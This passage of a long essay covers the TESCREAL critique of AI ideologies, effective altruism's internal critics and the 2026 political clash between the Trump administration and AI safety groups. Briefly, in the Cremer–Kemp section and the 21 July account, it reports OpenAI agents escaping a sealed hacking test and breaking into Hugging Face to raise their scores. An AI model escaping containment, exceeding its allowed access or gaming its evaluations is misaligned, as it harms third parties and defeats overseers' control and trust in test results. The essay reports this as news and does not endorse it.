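Gebru and Torres say that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies, and that not everyone associated with an ideology holds all the views described. Globaia repeats this qualification in its notes on the paper. Gebru and Torres's claim that the ideologies drive the race to AGI can be true even if most of the engineers have never heard of cosmism. The ideologies would then have to influence the race through founders and donors, so the claim depends on those people's motives.

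The evidence is good for a few founders. When DeepMind started in 2010, many computer scientists thought working on human-level AI was embarrassing. Transhumanists and singularitarians did not, and they were willing to fund it. A history of AGI companies would be incomplete without them.

The race to build AGI has two other serious explanations besides the TESCREAL bundle. One is the field's own ambition. Researchers at the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where AI got its name, already hoped to reproduce every feature of intelligence in a machine, three decades before the extropian movement began. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* describes how the term "AGI" caught on among researchers who thought their colleagues had become too absorbed in single tasks such as games. Joanna Bryson, who worked in the field at the time, took the term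 as an insult to everyone else's work. Such disputes are common in science and can arise without an ideology behind them.

The other rival explanation is profit, since a company that could automate most economically valuable work would become enormously rich, which is reason enough to try. To show that the ideologies made a difference, someone would need to find decisions that neither profit nor scientific ambition explains, such as an investor backing a laboratory that had no likely product. There were probably some in the early years, but they are harder to find after Google, Microsoft and Meta began competing for the same customers.

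### Where the ideas came from and whether it matters

Eugenics was a programme to improve the human population by controlling who had children. In its first wave, in the early twentieth century, American states forcibly sterilised people whom officials considered unfit. A second wave began late in the century and relied on genetic technology and parents' choices. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a summary of the paper, presents transhumanism as the link between eugenics and AGI. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later.

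Even if every link in this history is correct, it doesn't refute the views it describes. Philosophers call judging a claim by its origin the genetic fallacy. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical method of regression, and nobody rejects regression for that reason. The same argument would also count against the critics. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the EA Forum, traces their complaints about utopia and apocalypse to theological debates of the early and middle twentieth century.

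The critics reasonably answer that origins matter when an old assumption still affects what people do. For about two decades, for example, American laboratories used formulas that adjusted the estimated kidney function of Black patients upwards, partly on the assumption that they had more muscle. This made some patients look healthier than they were and could delay their placement on the transplant list. In 2021 a task force of kidney specialists recommended dropping the adjustment. The history of racial medicine might lead someone to suspect such a formula, but the proof that the old assumption still mattered was a number in the current formula that changed people's treatment.

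In AI, such a number might come from the idea of intelligence. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, accepts Gebru and Torres's claim that the TESCREAL bundle relies on the first eugenicists' conception of IQ. It bases this on their paper, so it isn't independent evidence.

Better evidence comes from Microsoft, whose researchers claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. They took their definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement by 52 psychologists, which also asserted that average IQ differs between racial groups. Despite this uncomfortable origin, the definition itself lists abilities such as reasoning, planning and learning from experience. If the researchers had taken the same list from another source, they would have given GPT-4 the same tests and got the same results. The claim about race would matter if, for example, a company used IQ-style scores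 to decide whose interests an AI system should serve.

The critics have more evidence when they turn to the opinions of influential people. In 1996 Bostrom claimed in an email to the extropians' list that Black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur. When the email resurfaced in 2023, he apologised and repudiated it. In a discussion of *The TESCREAL Bungle* on the EA Forum, one reader recalled that an early Bostrom paper listed less intelligent people having more children as a possible existential risk, although Bostrom did not think it very important. Another reader replied that Bostrom had made it his job to consider every such risk, however implausible.

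The readers also disagreed about a popular forum post that embraced the word "eugenics". One thought it supported the critics, while another said it mostly defended things society already does, such as forbidding incest. Part of the disagreement is about vocabulary. The view that parents should be allowed to choose an embryo without a genetic disease is fairly common in academic philosophy, but it horrifies many people in other humanities departments. Such a choice is morally very different from forced sterilisation, even if "eugenics" covers both. Still, some prominent people in these communities have held ugly views about race or reproduction. The claim that those views influence how anyone builds AI needs separate evidence.

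Gebru and Torres say that the old prejudices result in AI systems that harm marginalised groups. The previous section described many such harms, but most of them came from organisations outside the TESCREAL bundle. IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii made the systems tested in *Gender Shades*, and none of those systems was an attempt at AGI. An exam regulator was responsible for the British grading algorithm. Biased data, careless testing and indifference can produce discrimination even when transhumanist ideas play no part.

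Transhumanist ideas could still make these harms worse in some companies. A fair test would check whether AGI companies' products discriminate more than similar products from other firms, after allowing for differences in data and size. Without such a comparison, the claim that eugenic attitudes caused the harms is the weakest in the paper.

One EA Forum reader tried to put the eugenics charge in its most reasonable form. In this version, longtermists sometimes move money from the global poor to well-off people who might work on the long-term future. The people who gain are mostly white and the people who lose mostly aren't, so the policy could favour some groups over others without anyone intending it. It doesn't depend on any link to Huxley or Galton, and someone could check it against records of who received the money.

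### The replies

The most detailed reply is Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in June 2024 in *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Brennan accepts that people in Silicon Valley often share assumptions they don't notice, and that the acronym can help a confused outsider. But Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the seven views as if they held the rest. An effective altruist may believe that advanced AI is dangerous without wanting to live forever or settle other planets.

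Torres has since been more careful. According to a reader in the same EA Forum discussion, Torres seemed to avoid treating the movements as one entity in a list of answers published in June 2024. This makes the argument more accurate but less useful as an accusation. If membership of one movement doesn't imply belief in the others, readers learn little about a person's views from the label "TESCREAList".

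Brennan also thinks Torres misreads thought experiments. Yudkowsky once argued that it would be better to torture one person than to put dust specks in the eyes of more people than there are atoms in the universe. Philosophers use such cases to find out where a principle breaks down, and they ask equally unpleasant questions about burning buildings and embryos. Yudkowsky's argument sounds monstrous when read as a policy proposal, but the situation it describes could not arise.

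The more serious examples involve fanaticism. Torres, for instance, criticises Bostrom for letting a tiny cut in extinction risk outweigh many certain deaths. Brennan replies that philosophers in these communities treat such conclusions as paradoxes to solve, and that members talk about "getting off the crazy train", meaning that they refuse to follow an argument past a certain point. Brennan admits that nobody has a good rule for when to do this. That is a large admission, because it means that people rely on common sense rather than their theory to stop them from doing something terrible.

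Brennan therefore looks at what they do, and finds that Torres's list of worrying behaviour consists of things every social movement does, like fundraising, talking to governments and advising people on how to deal with journalists. Bankman-Fried is the obvious counterexample. Brennan points out that effective altruists universally condemned his fraud, but one forum reader thought he would probably not have committed it if effective altruism had not existed. Another thought he did it for the usual reasons, including overconfidence and a lack of controls. A single case doesn't settle this, but it makes it harder to call the danger purely theoretical.

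Brennan thinks the dispute over priorities is mostly about facts. Toby Ord estimates the chance that climate change will cause human extinction at about one in a thousand. A longtermist who accepted that estimate and thought AI was harmless would want drastic action on climate change. Longtermists prioritize AI because they think it is more likely than climate change to kill everyone.

The end of Brennan's essay is less convincing. Torres has called for slowing or halting technological innovation, and Brennan describes what that would do to premature babies and people who need ventilators. This is a strong argument against halting technology, but it doesn't show that Torres is wrong about the TESCREAL bundle. The essay also mostly leaves Gebru aside and does not address whether anyone can test AGI for safety. Brennan cut the eugenics charge from the article and answered it on a blog instead.

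James Hughes and Eli Sennesh attacked the idea a year earlier and more harshly, in a June 2023 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Hughes runs the institute, which he founded with Bostrom, so he knows transhumanism as an insider and has a stake in its reputation. They call TESCREAL a conspiracy theory that joins contradictory doctrines, and argue that the critics ignore each philosophy's progressive wing. A socialist who wants free gene therapy for everyone and a libertarian who wants no government may both be transhumanists, but they would build very different societies.

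Another EA Forum reader cited Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which describe a society run by benevolent AI where people routinely modify their genes and change sex. The society is thoroughly transhumanist, but it is also socialist and has no racial or gender hierarchy, and Banks himself was far to the left. So wanting to enhance human beings doesn't by itself commit anyone to right-wing politics.

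Calling Gebru and Torres's argument a "conspiracy theory" seems unfair, however. It requires no secret plan, only a group of people who know each other and read the same books, and most of the seven labels would fit Bostrom or Yudkowsky. Hughes and Sennesh make a stronger point when they complain that condemning the whole bundle makes it harder to think about the future at all. They returned to the subject in Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025) to discuss what an alternative futurism could look like.

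Oliver Habryka of LessWrong made a simpler complaint in a December 2024 podcast episode, *The Deep Lore of Lighthaven with Oliver Habryka*. He said he had never met a cosmist, although he was apparently great friends with them. The joke is fair, since one of the label's seven parts seems to have been included partly for the spelling. But it is a weak reply to a claim about influence, because ideas can reach people who never meet their authors. For example, Habryka's community talks about AGI all the time, and the man who popularised that term wrote a cosmist manifesto.

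Seth Lazar's criticism carries particular weight because he also opposes a narrowly technical approach to AI safety. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), he calls the TESCREAL account "highly polemical" and says it ignores many other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that being polemical is in the eye of the beholder, which addresses the complaint about tone but not the more important one about history. The account has to explain strands such as the Dartmouth researchers and the programmers who were simply bored with chess.

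### Doomers and accelerationists in one bundle

The hardest case for the paper's argument is the conflict between doomers and accelerationists, who want advanced AI built as quickly as possible. Yudkowsky wants AI research paused indefinitely. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks AI will be humanity's most beneficial invention and that people who delay it will be responsible for deaths. Gebru and Torres place both men in the TESCREAL bundle. Torres (2023) reports in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that Andreessen's Twitter profile included the word "TESCREAList" for a while. This may have been a joke at the critics' expense.

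Torres told Religion News Service that the two sides are having a family dispute, which can be vicious even though family members "share most everything else". Brennan agrees up to a point, saying that Yudkowsky and Andreessen both think that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI is among the most important technologies shaping it, and that our descendants can and should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whom a medieval peasant would find very similar because both believe in elections and free speech.

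The comparison also shows the limit of the label. Knowing the term "liberal democracy" helps the peasant understand why there is an election, but not who wants to raise taxes. Similarly, the bundle helps explain why two rich and influential groups argue about superintelligence when most people are worried about something else. It doesn't predict which of them will support a pause, because it fits people who want one and people who compare delay to murder equally well.

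Longtermism in particular favors delaying AI if the delay makes it safer, contrary to what the grouping suggests. Suppose that AI would greatly improve the future, and that waiting ten years would make it less likely to kill everyone. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate, humanity has 10^14 lives ahead of it, of which about a billion, or one in 100,000, fall within any ten years. Even if the delay made all those billion lives worthless, a longtermist should accept it if it cut the risk of extinction by more than one in 100,000.

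If only the eight billion people alive today count, delay is much harder to justify. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would have prevented all of those deaths, a ten-year delay would result in 600 million deaths, or 7.5% of everyone alive. The delay would then be justified only if it lowered the risk by more than 7.5 percentage points.

Both calculations are crude, and their results change if a rival would build the system in the meantime or if a temporary delay might become permanent. Even so, they show why people who care about the distant future usually have reason to be patient. As Brennan describes it, Andreessen's case for speed is that AI could help starving people and sick children. Calling him a longtermist hides that his strongest argument is about the present.

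Gebru and Torres can reply that fear of AI has not reliably slowed anyone down. *Whose Safety?* argues that the threat of apocalypse has driven members of the bundle to try to develop AGI first. This accurately describes people who think AGI could kill everyone but build it because they trust themselves more than their competitors. The concept of the bundle is most useful here, because someone who assumes that AGI is inevitable, and wonderful if it goes right, can easily treat a warning as a reason to race. But it doesn't describe Yudkowsky, who has asked everyone to stop building AGI.

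It also puts Torres in an odd position. According to Brennan, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research that might be permanent. On the most urgent policy question, Torres is therefore much closer to Yudkowsky than Yudkowsky is to Andreessen. They would still disagree about what to do afterwards, because Yudkowsky hopes for a future in space and Torres doesn't, but they could leave that unresolved for a long time.

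Other groupings might sort these people better. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* uses the term "up wing" for people who see radical technological development as a way out of political and ethical conflict. The term fits Andreessen much better than it fits a man who wants research paused indefinitely, and applying it to Andreessen doesn't require tracing where his ideas came from.

Bristow and colleagues suggest separating the concept of AI safety from particular conceptions of it, as philosophers do with justice. Nearly everyone favours justice, but people disagree about what it requires. Likewise, someone can want AI to be safe while rejecting the idea that AGI is humanity's destiny. On this view, the TESCREAL critique applies to one conception of safety, and the sensible response is to propose a better one and recognise good faith where it exists. Treating the whole field as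 morally impure would also condemn the researchers who agree with Gebru and Torres that nobody knows how to show that an AGI system is safe.

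## Criticism from inside the communities

Some of the most persistent critics of these communities belong to them, or did until recently. Most accept that AI or an engineered pandemic could kill very many people, and that ways to prevent this should be studied. They object to how the communities govern themselves and treat people who disagree. EuanMcLean's *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made?* (2024) summarises interviews with 17 AI safety experts, who complained of insularity, too much abstract reasoning and too close a relationship with the leading AI companies. Some wondered whether the movement had done more good than harm.

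### The methods of existential-risk research

The best-known critique is *Democratising Risk*, published in December 2021 by Carla Zoe Cremer, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Luke Kemp, who worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The paper calls the study of global catastrophes vital but argues that the field's methods are not yet fit for purpose. It most criticises the work of Nick Bostrom, who directed Cremer's institute.

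Cremer and Kemp criticise what they call the "techno-utopian approach", which combines strong longtermism with transhumanism and total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being. Bostrom counts a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the highest achievable economic productivity and control over nature, as an existential catastrophe. Under this definition, it would be an existential catastrophe if humanity lived fairly and sustainably for another billion years without much new technology, or if it went extinct in a nuclear war next year. Cremer and Kemp suspect that few people would put the two in the same category.

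Toby Ord later defined existential risk only in terms of destroying humanity's long-term potential. He wants humanity to make itself safe first and then take its time deciding what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp object that nobody can identify threats to our potential without some idea of what it is. They concede that extinction is an easier case, since it rules out almost every future that anyone might want. They therefore propose separating the study of what could kill everyone from the ethics of how bad that would be. This seems right, and AI safety researchers could do it without settling any question about future people.

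They also think the field's picture of risk is too simple. Its researchers tend to list hazards, such as asteroids, engineered viruses and AI, and ask whether each could kill everyone. Climate scientists and disaster researchers also study who is exposed to a hazard, how vulnerable they are, and what harm the response might do. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, reprinted 2024) gives the example of spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. On its own, this doesn't look like a threat to humanity. But if a war or a solar flare stopped the spraying for a long time, all the warming it had masked would arrive quickly, on top of the first disaster.

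They classed AI as a speculative hazard, and thought such hazards got priority partly because nobody could rule the scenarios out. Calling AI speculative looks less justified now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face. Their model of risk has held up better, because the damage depended on weak containment and the company's exposure as well as the agents' capabilities.

The paper also criticized the field for treating technology as unstoppable. If new technology causes most of the danger, it argued, more researchers should consider stopping it. There are precedents for doing so. The United States used weather modification to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War, and a 1976 convention against hostile uses seems to have curtailed further research. The criticism was fair in 2021, but much of the field has since called for a pause or a slowdown, probably more because of the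 speed of AI progress than because of the paper.

Cremer and Kemp's last worry is that the proposed safeguards could be dangerous. Bostrom has imagined a technology so cheap and destructive that a single person could devastate civilisation. One safeguard he considered was for the state to monitor every citizen through a wearable device with cameras and microphones. Cremer and Kemp fear that an autocrat would adopt the surveillance and ignore the thought experiment. They cite a study of natural disasters that found more deaths where governments used more emergency powers, even after allowing for the size of the disaster. They could have given Bostrom more credit for making his argument conditional on such a technology existing. But his article lists worldwide surveillance in a box of policy implications, and policymakers who read only the box might miss that condition.

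### Who should judge the risk

Cremer and Kemp want a wider range of scholars in the field and want assemblies of ordinary citizens to approve its policy recommendations. In one survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers were consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, and total utilitarians are a small part of that group. They admit that an unusual view may still be correct, but argue that it is reckless to stake everyone's future on one such view while moral philosophers disagree.

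One objection is that future people have no vote. Present voters might accept a small risk to their great-grandchildren in return for lower taxes, and democracies have been slow to deal with climate change. Cremer and Kemp answer that the public is often more cautious than its government, and that citizens' assemblies on climate have recommended sweeping changes. They also expect voters to reject risks that could kill them. This last argument is a good one about AI if the danger is a few years away, as many safety researchers believe, but it is weaker for dangers centuries away.

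Citizens in an assembly can decide how much risk they will accept for a cure for cancer, but they would have to rely on researchers to tell them whether a method for catching deceptive AI works, so the range of researchers matters too.

### The dispute over publication

Cremer wrote in a post on the EA Forum that some senior scholars had tried to prevent the paper's publication because they feared it would offend funders, Open Philanthropy in particular, and cost the authors or their institutes money. She said that she and Kemp had lost friends and collaborators over the paper. She added that they did not know whether the fear about funding was justified, and that other effective altruists had disagreed politely and improved the paper. She and Kemp thank almost two dozen reviewers in the published version.

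Two of the most important funders replied under the post. Nick Beckstead, who then ran FTX's foundation, wrote that such criticism would not count against anyone in his funding decisions. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy agreed and said he was glad the post was published.

The promises seem sincere, but they don't solve the problem. Researchers who depend on grants seldom learn why an application failed, so they can't check whether a funder has kept its promise. If they stay silent to be safe, the field loses their criticism even if no funder would have punished them. Cremer's account is good evidence that researchers fear retaliation, but it doesn't show that any funder retaliated.

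Kemp thinks the pressure is mostly subtler. In MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism, where the far future counts a lot more* (2022), he says a few funders select the ideas that appeal to them, perhaps unconsciously, and people who want to rise learn to talk in those terms. He told Jones and Klemperer for *Effective Altruism, Longtermism, and democracy* (2022) that it is almost impossible to work on catastrophic risk without dealing with effective altruists, because they are the main funders.

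In her post, Cremer asked for protection for whistleblowers, money for critical work, transparent funding decisions and more bottom-up control over grants. Kemp told Jones and Klemperer that the reforms "never got taken up", and blamed members' deference to their leaders. One commenter on the EA Forum rejected Cremer and Kemp's overall approach but thought some of the measures were necessary, saying that any well-run organisation needs an ombudsman, clear rules on whistleblowing and disclosure of conflicts of interest.

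In the same interview, however, Kemp said that he uses GiveWell and that effective altruism may have done more good than harm so far.

### Do similar people make similar mistakes?

In January 2023 about ten effective altruists, most of whom worked on existential risk, published "Doing EA Better", a critique of more than 20,000 words. They had written most of it before FTX collapsed, and they stayed anonymous because they feared for their careers and future grants.

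The post's main argument comes from research on collective intelligence, which studies why some groups reason better than others. The rationalist community tries to improve individuals' thinking, but the post argues that a group's composition and structure matter more, and that a diverse, egalitarian group will often reason better than a uniform, hierarchical one.

Suppose the right answer to a question is 100. Three people with the same training all guess 130, so their average is off by 30. Three people with different backgrounds guess 60, 100 and 155. Individually they miss by slightly more, about 32 on average, but their average guess is 105, which is off by only 5 because the high and low errors mostly cancel.

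This only works if the newcomers make different mistakes. Three people from different countries who have all read the same misleading article may be wrong in the same way. Nobody knows how likely AI is to kill everyone, so nobody can check whether the errors in people's estimates cancel.

Cremer and Kemp rely on a related result by the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which a varied group of problem-solvers outperforms a more uniform group of individually better ones. In the model, the best individuals tend to use similar methods and get stuck at the same point, while someone with a different method can still make progress. But the model assumes that everyone recognises a better answer when they see it, which is usually true of programmers looking for a bug but not of forecasters arguing about extinction. The result therefore gives AI safety researchers a strong reason to bring in outsiders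 to look for flaws in their tests, but a weaker reason to expect a diverse panel to forecast extinction more accurately.

Effective altruism is not very diverse. In a 2020 survey cited by MIT Technology Review, 71% of its members were male and 76% were white. "Doing EA Better" also criticises the term "value-aligned", which organisations use when hiring or awarding grants. The term is supposed to mean wanting to do the most good, but the post claims that in practice it means accepting a set of views that includes longtermism, utilitarianism and a rationalist way of reasoning, and that organisations prefer inexperienced people who accept these views to outside experts who don't.

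One forum user tested the communities' reputation for foresight by checking the popular claim that LessWrong users saw Covid-19 coming before almost everyone else. On 2 February 2020, *The New York Times* reported that many leading experts expected a pandemic. The worried posts on LessWrong began in mid-February or later. The most prominent post urging people to prepare came on 28 February, two days after Canada's health minister advised people to stockpile food and medicine. This suggests that LessWrong users did about as well as an attentive newspaper reader, though the evidence is one person's search of one website.

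### Conflicts of interest

In August 2022 a pseudonymous writer with no ties to the movement argued in "The Effective Altruism movement is not above conflicts of interest" that the movement depended on Sam Bankman-Fried's money and so had a reason to protect his reputation and go easy on cryptocurrency. For example, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours had published a very favourable profile of him that presented his donations as admirable, without warning readers that they might bias the coverage.

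FTX collapsed less than three months later. *What Can the Philanthropic Sector Take from the Downfall of Samuel Bankman-Fried* (Carmichael, 2023) quotes the essay's warning that a scandal around Bankman-Fried would "inevitably" damage effective altruism. The writer had not predicted fraud, and based the warning only on the observation that the movement had tied its name to one man and had few safeguards apart from open forums and invitations to criticise.

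A forum commenter replied that every source of money creates conflicts, including government grants. A charity that depends on thousands of small donors will be tempted to do whatever looks good to them. That is true, but it is a reason to disclose conflicts, as the essay had recommended first. The essay also recommended that the movement consider how much independence it would give up for more money. The commenter made a stronger point that a conflict matters most when the donor's business is close to the charity's subject. A kidney charity can take a social media fortune with little danger, but a group that advises parents on screen time should probably refuse it.

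### AI and the other causes

In 2025 some effective altruists complained that AI had displaced the movement's other causes. 80,000 Hours, which used to help people compare causes, had shifted its main focus to AI, and some local groups had renamed themselves after AI safety. There are two versions of the complaint, which depend on very different beliefs about AI.

One criticism comes from people who think AI may well be the most important problem. An essay reposted on the EA Forum describes a lightly fictionalised retreat of about 25 people, where three or four were vegetarian or vegan. The writer would once have expected about 70%. When someone gave a talk on earning money to donate, most of the audience nodded politely and a few took mild offence.

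The author fears that organisations that hide their ethical aims to win allies will eventually forget them. A commenter described how this could happen. Among effective altruists, people gain status by caring about extinction, so even a vain person has a reason to work on it. In Washington, people gain status by working on whatever is in the news, so someone who moves there may change priorities without noticing.

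The essay's author also criticises an introductory AI safety course because a summary of its readings covers discrimination, copyright and the exploitation of workers before what the author considers the real risks. AI ethics researchers accuse the safety community of neglecting these same harms, so an organisation that tries to satisfy one group of critics will annoy the other.

The second version comes from people who doubt that AGI is near. One former enthusiast misses the movement of about 2015, when global poverty came first and AGI was a marginal interest. The writer also dislikes the spread of LessWrong's jargon and is disgusted by forum users who play down sexual harassment and racism. If AGI is close, that greatly weakens the case for restoring the old priorities, but not the complaint about harassment.

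A commenter replied that the community's conversation may have changed more than its spending. From a quick look at Open Philanthropy's website, the commenter found that grants for poverty and animal welfare in early 2025 were well below their 2018 level but well above their 2015 level. The commenter admitted that two months of data can't settle the matter.

The change in status began well before 2025. Cremer wrote in *Vox* that in 2019 someone leaked her a draft from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) that proposed scoring people who attended its conferences. The draft gave points for intelligence only above an IQ of 120. It gave low scores to people who worked on poverty or climate change and the highest scores to those who worked on AI or for effective altruist organisations. Some forum users compared the proposal to the databases that all charities keep on potential donors, though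 few charities probably record estimates of their supporters' IQs.

### Inviting criticism, rewarding it and acting on it

Effective altruists often answer such complaints by pointing out that they ask for criticism. This is true, and few political parties or churches do anything similar. GiveWell and CEA both have web pages called "Our Mistakes". In June 2022 CEA launched a contest for critiques of the movement, and FTX's Future Fund offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for critical perspectives on AI.

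The communities reward some kinds of criticism more than others. The contest's top prizes went to a review of GiveWell's cost-effectiveness model and a review of an influential forecast of when advanced AI might arrive. The essay on conflicts of interest won nothing, although a panellist highlighted it for pointing out an important risk. According to "Doing EA Better", another user deleted a comment giving reasons to distrust Bankman-Fried because it received so many downvotes.

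"Doing EA Better", an anonymous essay, argues that this is typical. It says the movement welcomes "shallow" critiques, which correct technical details in the movement's own language, but resists "deep" ones, which question its basic assumptions or its leaders. Judges have an innocent reason to prefer shallow critiques, since an error in a spreadsheet is easier to check than a claim about power. But a movement that mainly rewards easily checked claims can miss problems like those raised in the essay on conflicts of interest.

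The effective altruism movement has acted on some technical criticism. In 2022 the Happier Lives Institute, a research group close to the movement, pointed out that GiveWell's model of deworming ignored the possibility that the benefits fade over time. GiveWell agreed, said it would have recommended several million dollars less for deworming if it had accounted for this, and paid the critics a prize. There are far fewer examples of the movement acting on criticism about power and governance.

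| What critics asked for | What happened |
|---|---|
| Less power for a few leaders | William MacAskill left the board of Effective Ventures, the parent charity of CEA and 80,000 Hours, in 2023. The charity then announced that its projects would become independent. |
| Better rules on boards, conflicts of interest and whistleblowing | A small project that included Julia Wise, CEA's community liaison, studied reforms in 2023. It could recommend changes but not impose them. |
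| A more diverse membership | CEA supported a mentorship scheme for women and nonbinary people and helped to hold conferences in more countries. |
| Openness about the scoring draft | Its instigator told Cremer that CEA had dropped the idea and agreed that members should know about it. She says that nobody ever told them. |
| A say for members over grants | In 2023 EA Forum users voted on how to divide a donation fund worth tens of thousands of dollars. The large funders kept control of their own money. |

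The changes at Effective Ventures are the most substantial, but they came after FTX's bankruptcy had brought legal trouble and bad publicity, so the critics can't take much credit for them.

The last request is the hardest to grant. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who fund Open Philanthropy, have no duty to let strangers vote on how they spend their fortune. Anyone can call themselves an effective altruist, so a vote over real money would attract people who joined only to win it. "Doing EA Better" anticipated some of this and suggested starting with small pots of money to test which ways of deciding work best. The forum's vote was roughly that kind of experiment. By December 2021, according to Cremer and Kemp, Open Philanthropy had made $196 million in grants on the risks of AI, and the forum's members had no vote on them.

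## The attack from the Trump administration and the technology industry

Cremer and Kemp accepted that AI might cause a catastrophe but complained that a few donors had too much say in how people study that risk. President Trump's officials and the investors close to them also complain about donors, but most of them think the danger is small or invented.

In the strongest version of their argument, an unelected network funded by a few technology fortunes pays for the research that finds AI dangerous, the groups that lobby about it and the people who would test AI models under new laws, so it has every reason to exaggerate the danger. The rules it wants would, they say, be so expensive that only the largest AI companies could afford to comply, and one of those companies, Anthropic, grew out of the same network. They add that China wouldn't follow the rules, so the United States would give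 up its lead to guard against something that may never happen.

### From the accelerationists to David Sacks

Marc Andreessen argued in his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World" that some supporters of AI safety stood to profit from regulation. He borrowed the phrase "Baptists and bootleggers" from the economist Bruce Yandle. Baptists supported Prohibition because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers gained from it because they sold illegal alcohol. Andreessen thought AI safety had both kinds of supporter, and that its bootleggers were chief executives who hoped regulation would protect them from start-ups. On this account, nobody needs to lie about the danger, because people who sincerely believe in it can still help those executives profit.

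His "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" that October was cruder, and listed both "existential risk" and "tech ethics" as enemy ideas. Other accelerationists had begun to call themselves "effective accelerationists" to mock EA. They were mostly investors, engineers and anonymous social media users, but by 2025 a man who shared much of their outlook was advising the president.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the White House "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a very friendly account, follows his criticism of Anthropic from May 2025. He said then on *All-In*, the podcast he co-hosts, that losing control of a superintelligence was a legitimate worry, but that Anthropic hyped such worries far beyond the evidence. Anthropic was also causing the White House trouble that month by lobbying Congress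 against a ban on state AI laws, as Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill*.

In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Dario Amodei replied with a blog post about how much he and the administration agreed on, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025). Sacks later described a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that he said included former Biden officials.

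One of those officials, Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation think tank, was already a target. Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*, published in September 2025, quoted a former defence official who accused him of helping effective altruists to "infiltrate" government. RAND disputed the label and said it did not approach AI through the lens of existential threat. But Matheny had told an effective altruist audience in 2017 that they should take government jobs, because even fairly junior posts carry great influence. Most political movements give their followers the same advice, but his remarks are still better evidence of a plan than almost anything in the later investigations, because he stated the plan himself.

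### Summer and autumn 2026

By the summer, Anthropic and the administration were already fighting. Tangermann reports in *Agnus Amodei* that Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's software after the company refused to let it be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for killer drones. In June, the administration blocked foreign access to the company's most advanced models on national-security grounds, according to RedState's *Trump* (2026).

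On 21 July OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. OpenAI had been testing its agents' hacking skills in a sealed environment. Hindustan Times' *Trump slams AI critics after Anthropic CEO, OpenAI chief raise alarm* explains that the agents found a flaw in an internal service for downloading approved software and used it to reach the open internet. They then worked out that Hugging Face might hold material related to the test, and broke in to improve their scores.

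Two days later the Democrat Ted Lieu introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in Congress, and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced an amended version of his own AI bill. On 28 July about 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the government to slow down the automation of AI development. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it.

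In August Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was promoting an industry-funded standards body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Sacks called the idea a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. On 26 August two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September. In a post quoted by RedState, he wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

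On 12 September, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators get the same access as employees, that companies in democracies adopt common standards, and that governments coordinate with each other. Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded warmly.

Trump first responded the next day, on a visit to Ireland, by blaming "negative forces". On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and called the campaign against AI and data centres a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) describes how Trump then phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at the *All-In* podcast's conference, and told the crowd over the speakerphone that robots would not be taking over.

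By the next day, the Defense Department had posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" over a picture of Trump. Its research chief, Emil Michael, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. On 17 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy.

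The memo about "shrimp over families" circulated in the White House the following week. Curi and Caputo report that a Trump political adviser outside the White House staff wrote it. It names Amodei as one of the people who built the EA network, and calls his family's ties to EA "The Anthropic knot". It also brings up abortion, veganism and civil rights for digital minds, without directly connecting any of them to Amodei. He and his sister say they are not effective altruists.

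*Panic-inducing* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Moreno joined the criticism on 5 October, accusing Amodei of alarmism ahead of Anthropic's share listing. Anthropic went ahead with the listing. On 30 November, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and said that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Sacks replied that the regulatory capture "could not be more obvious".

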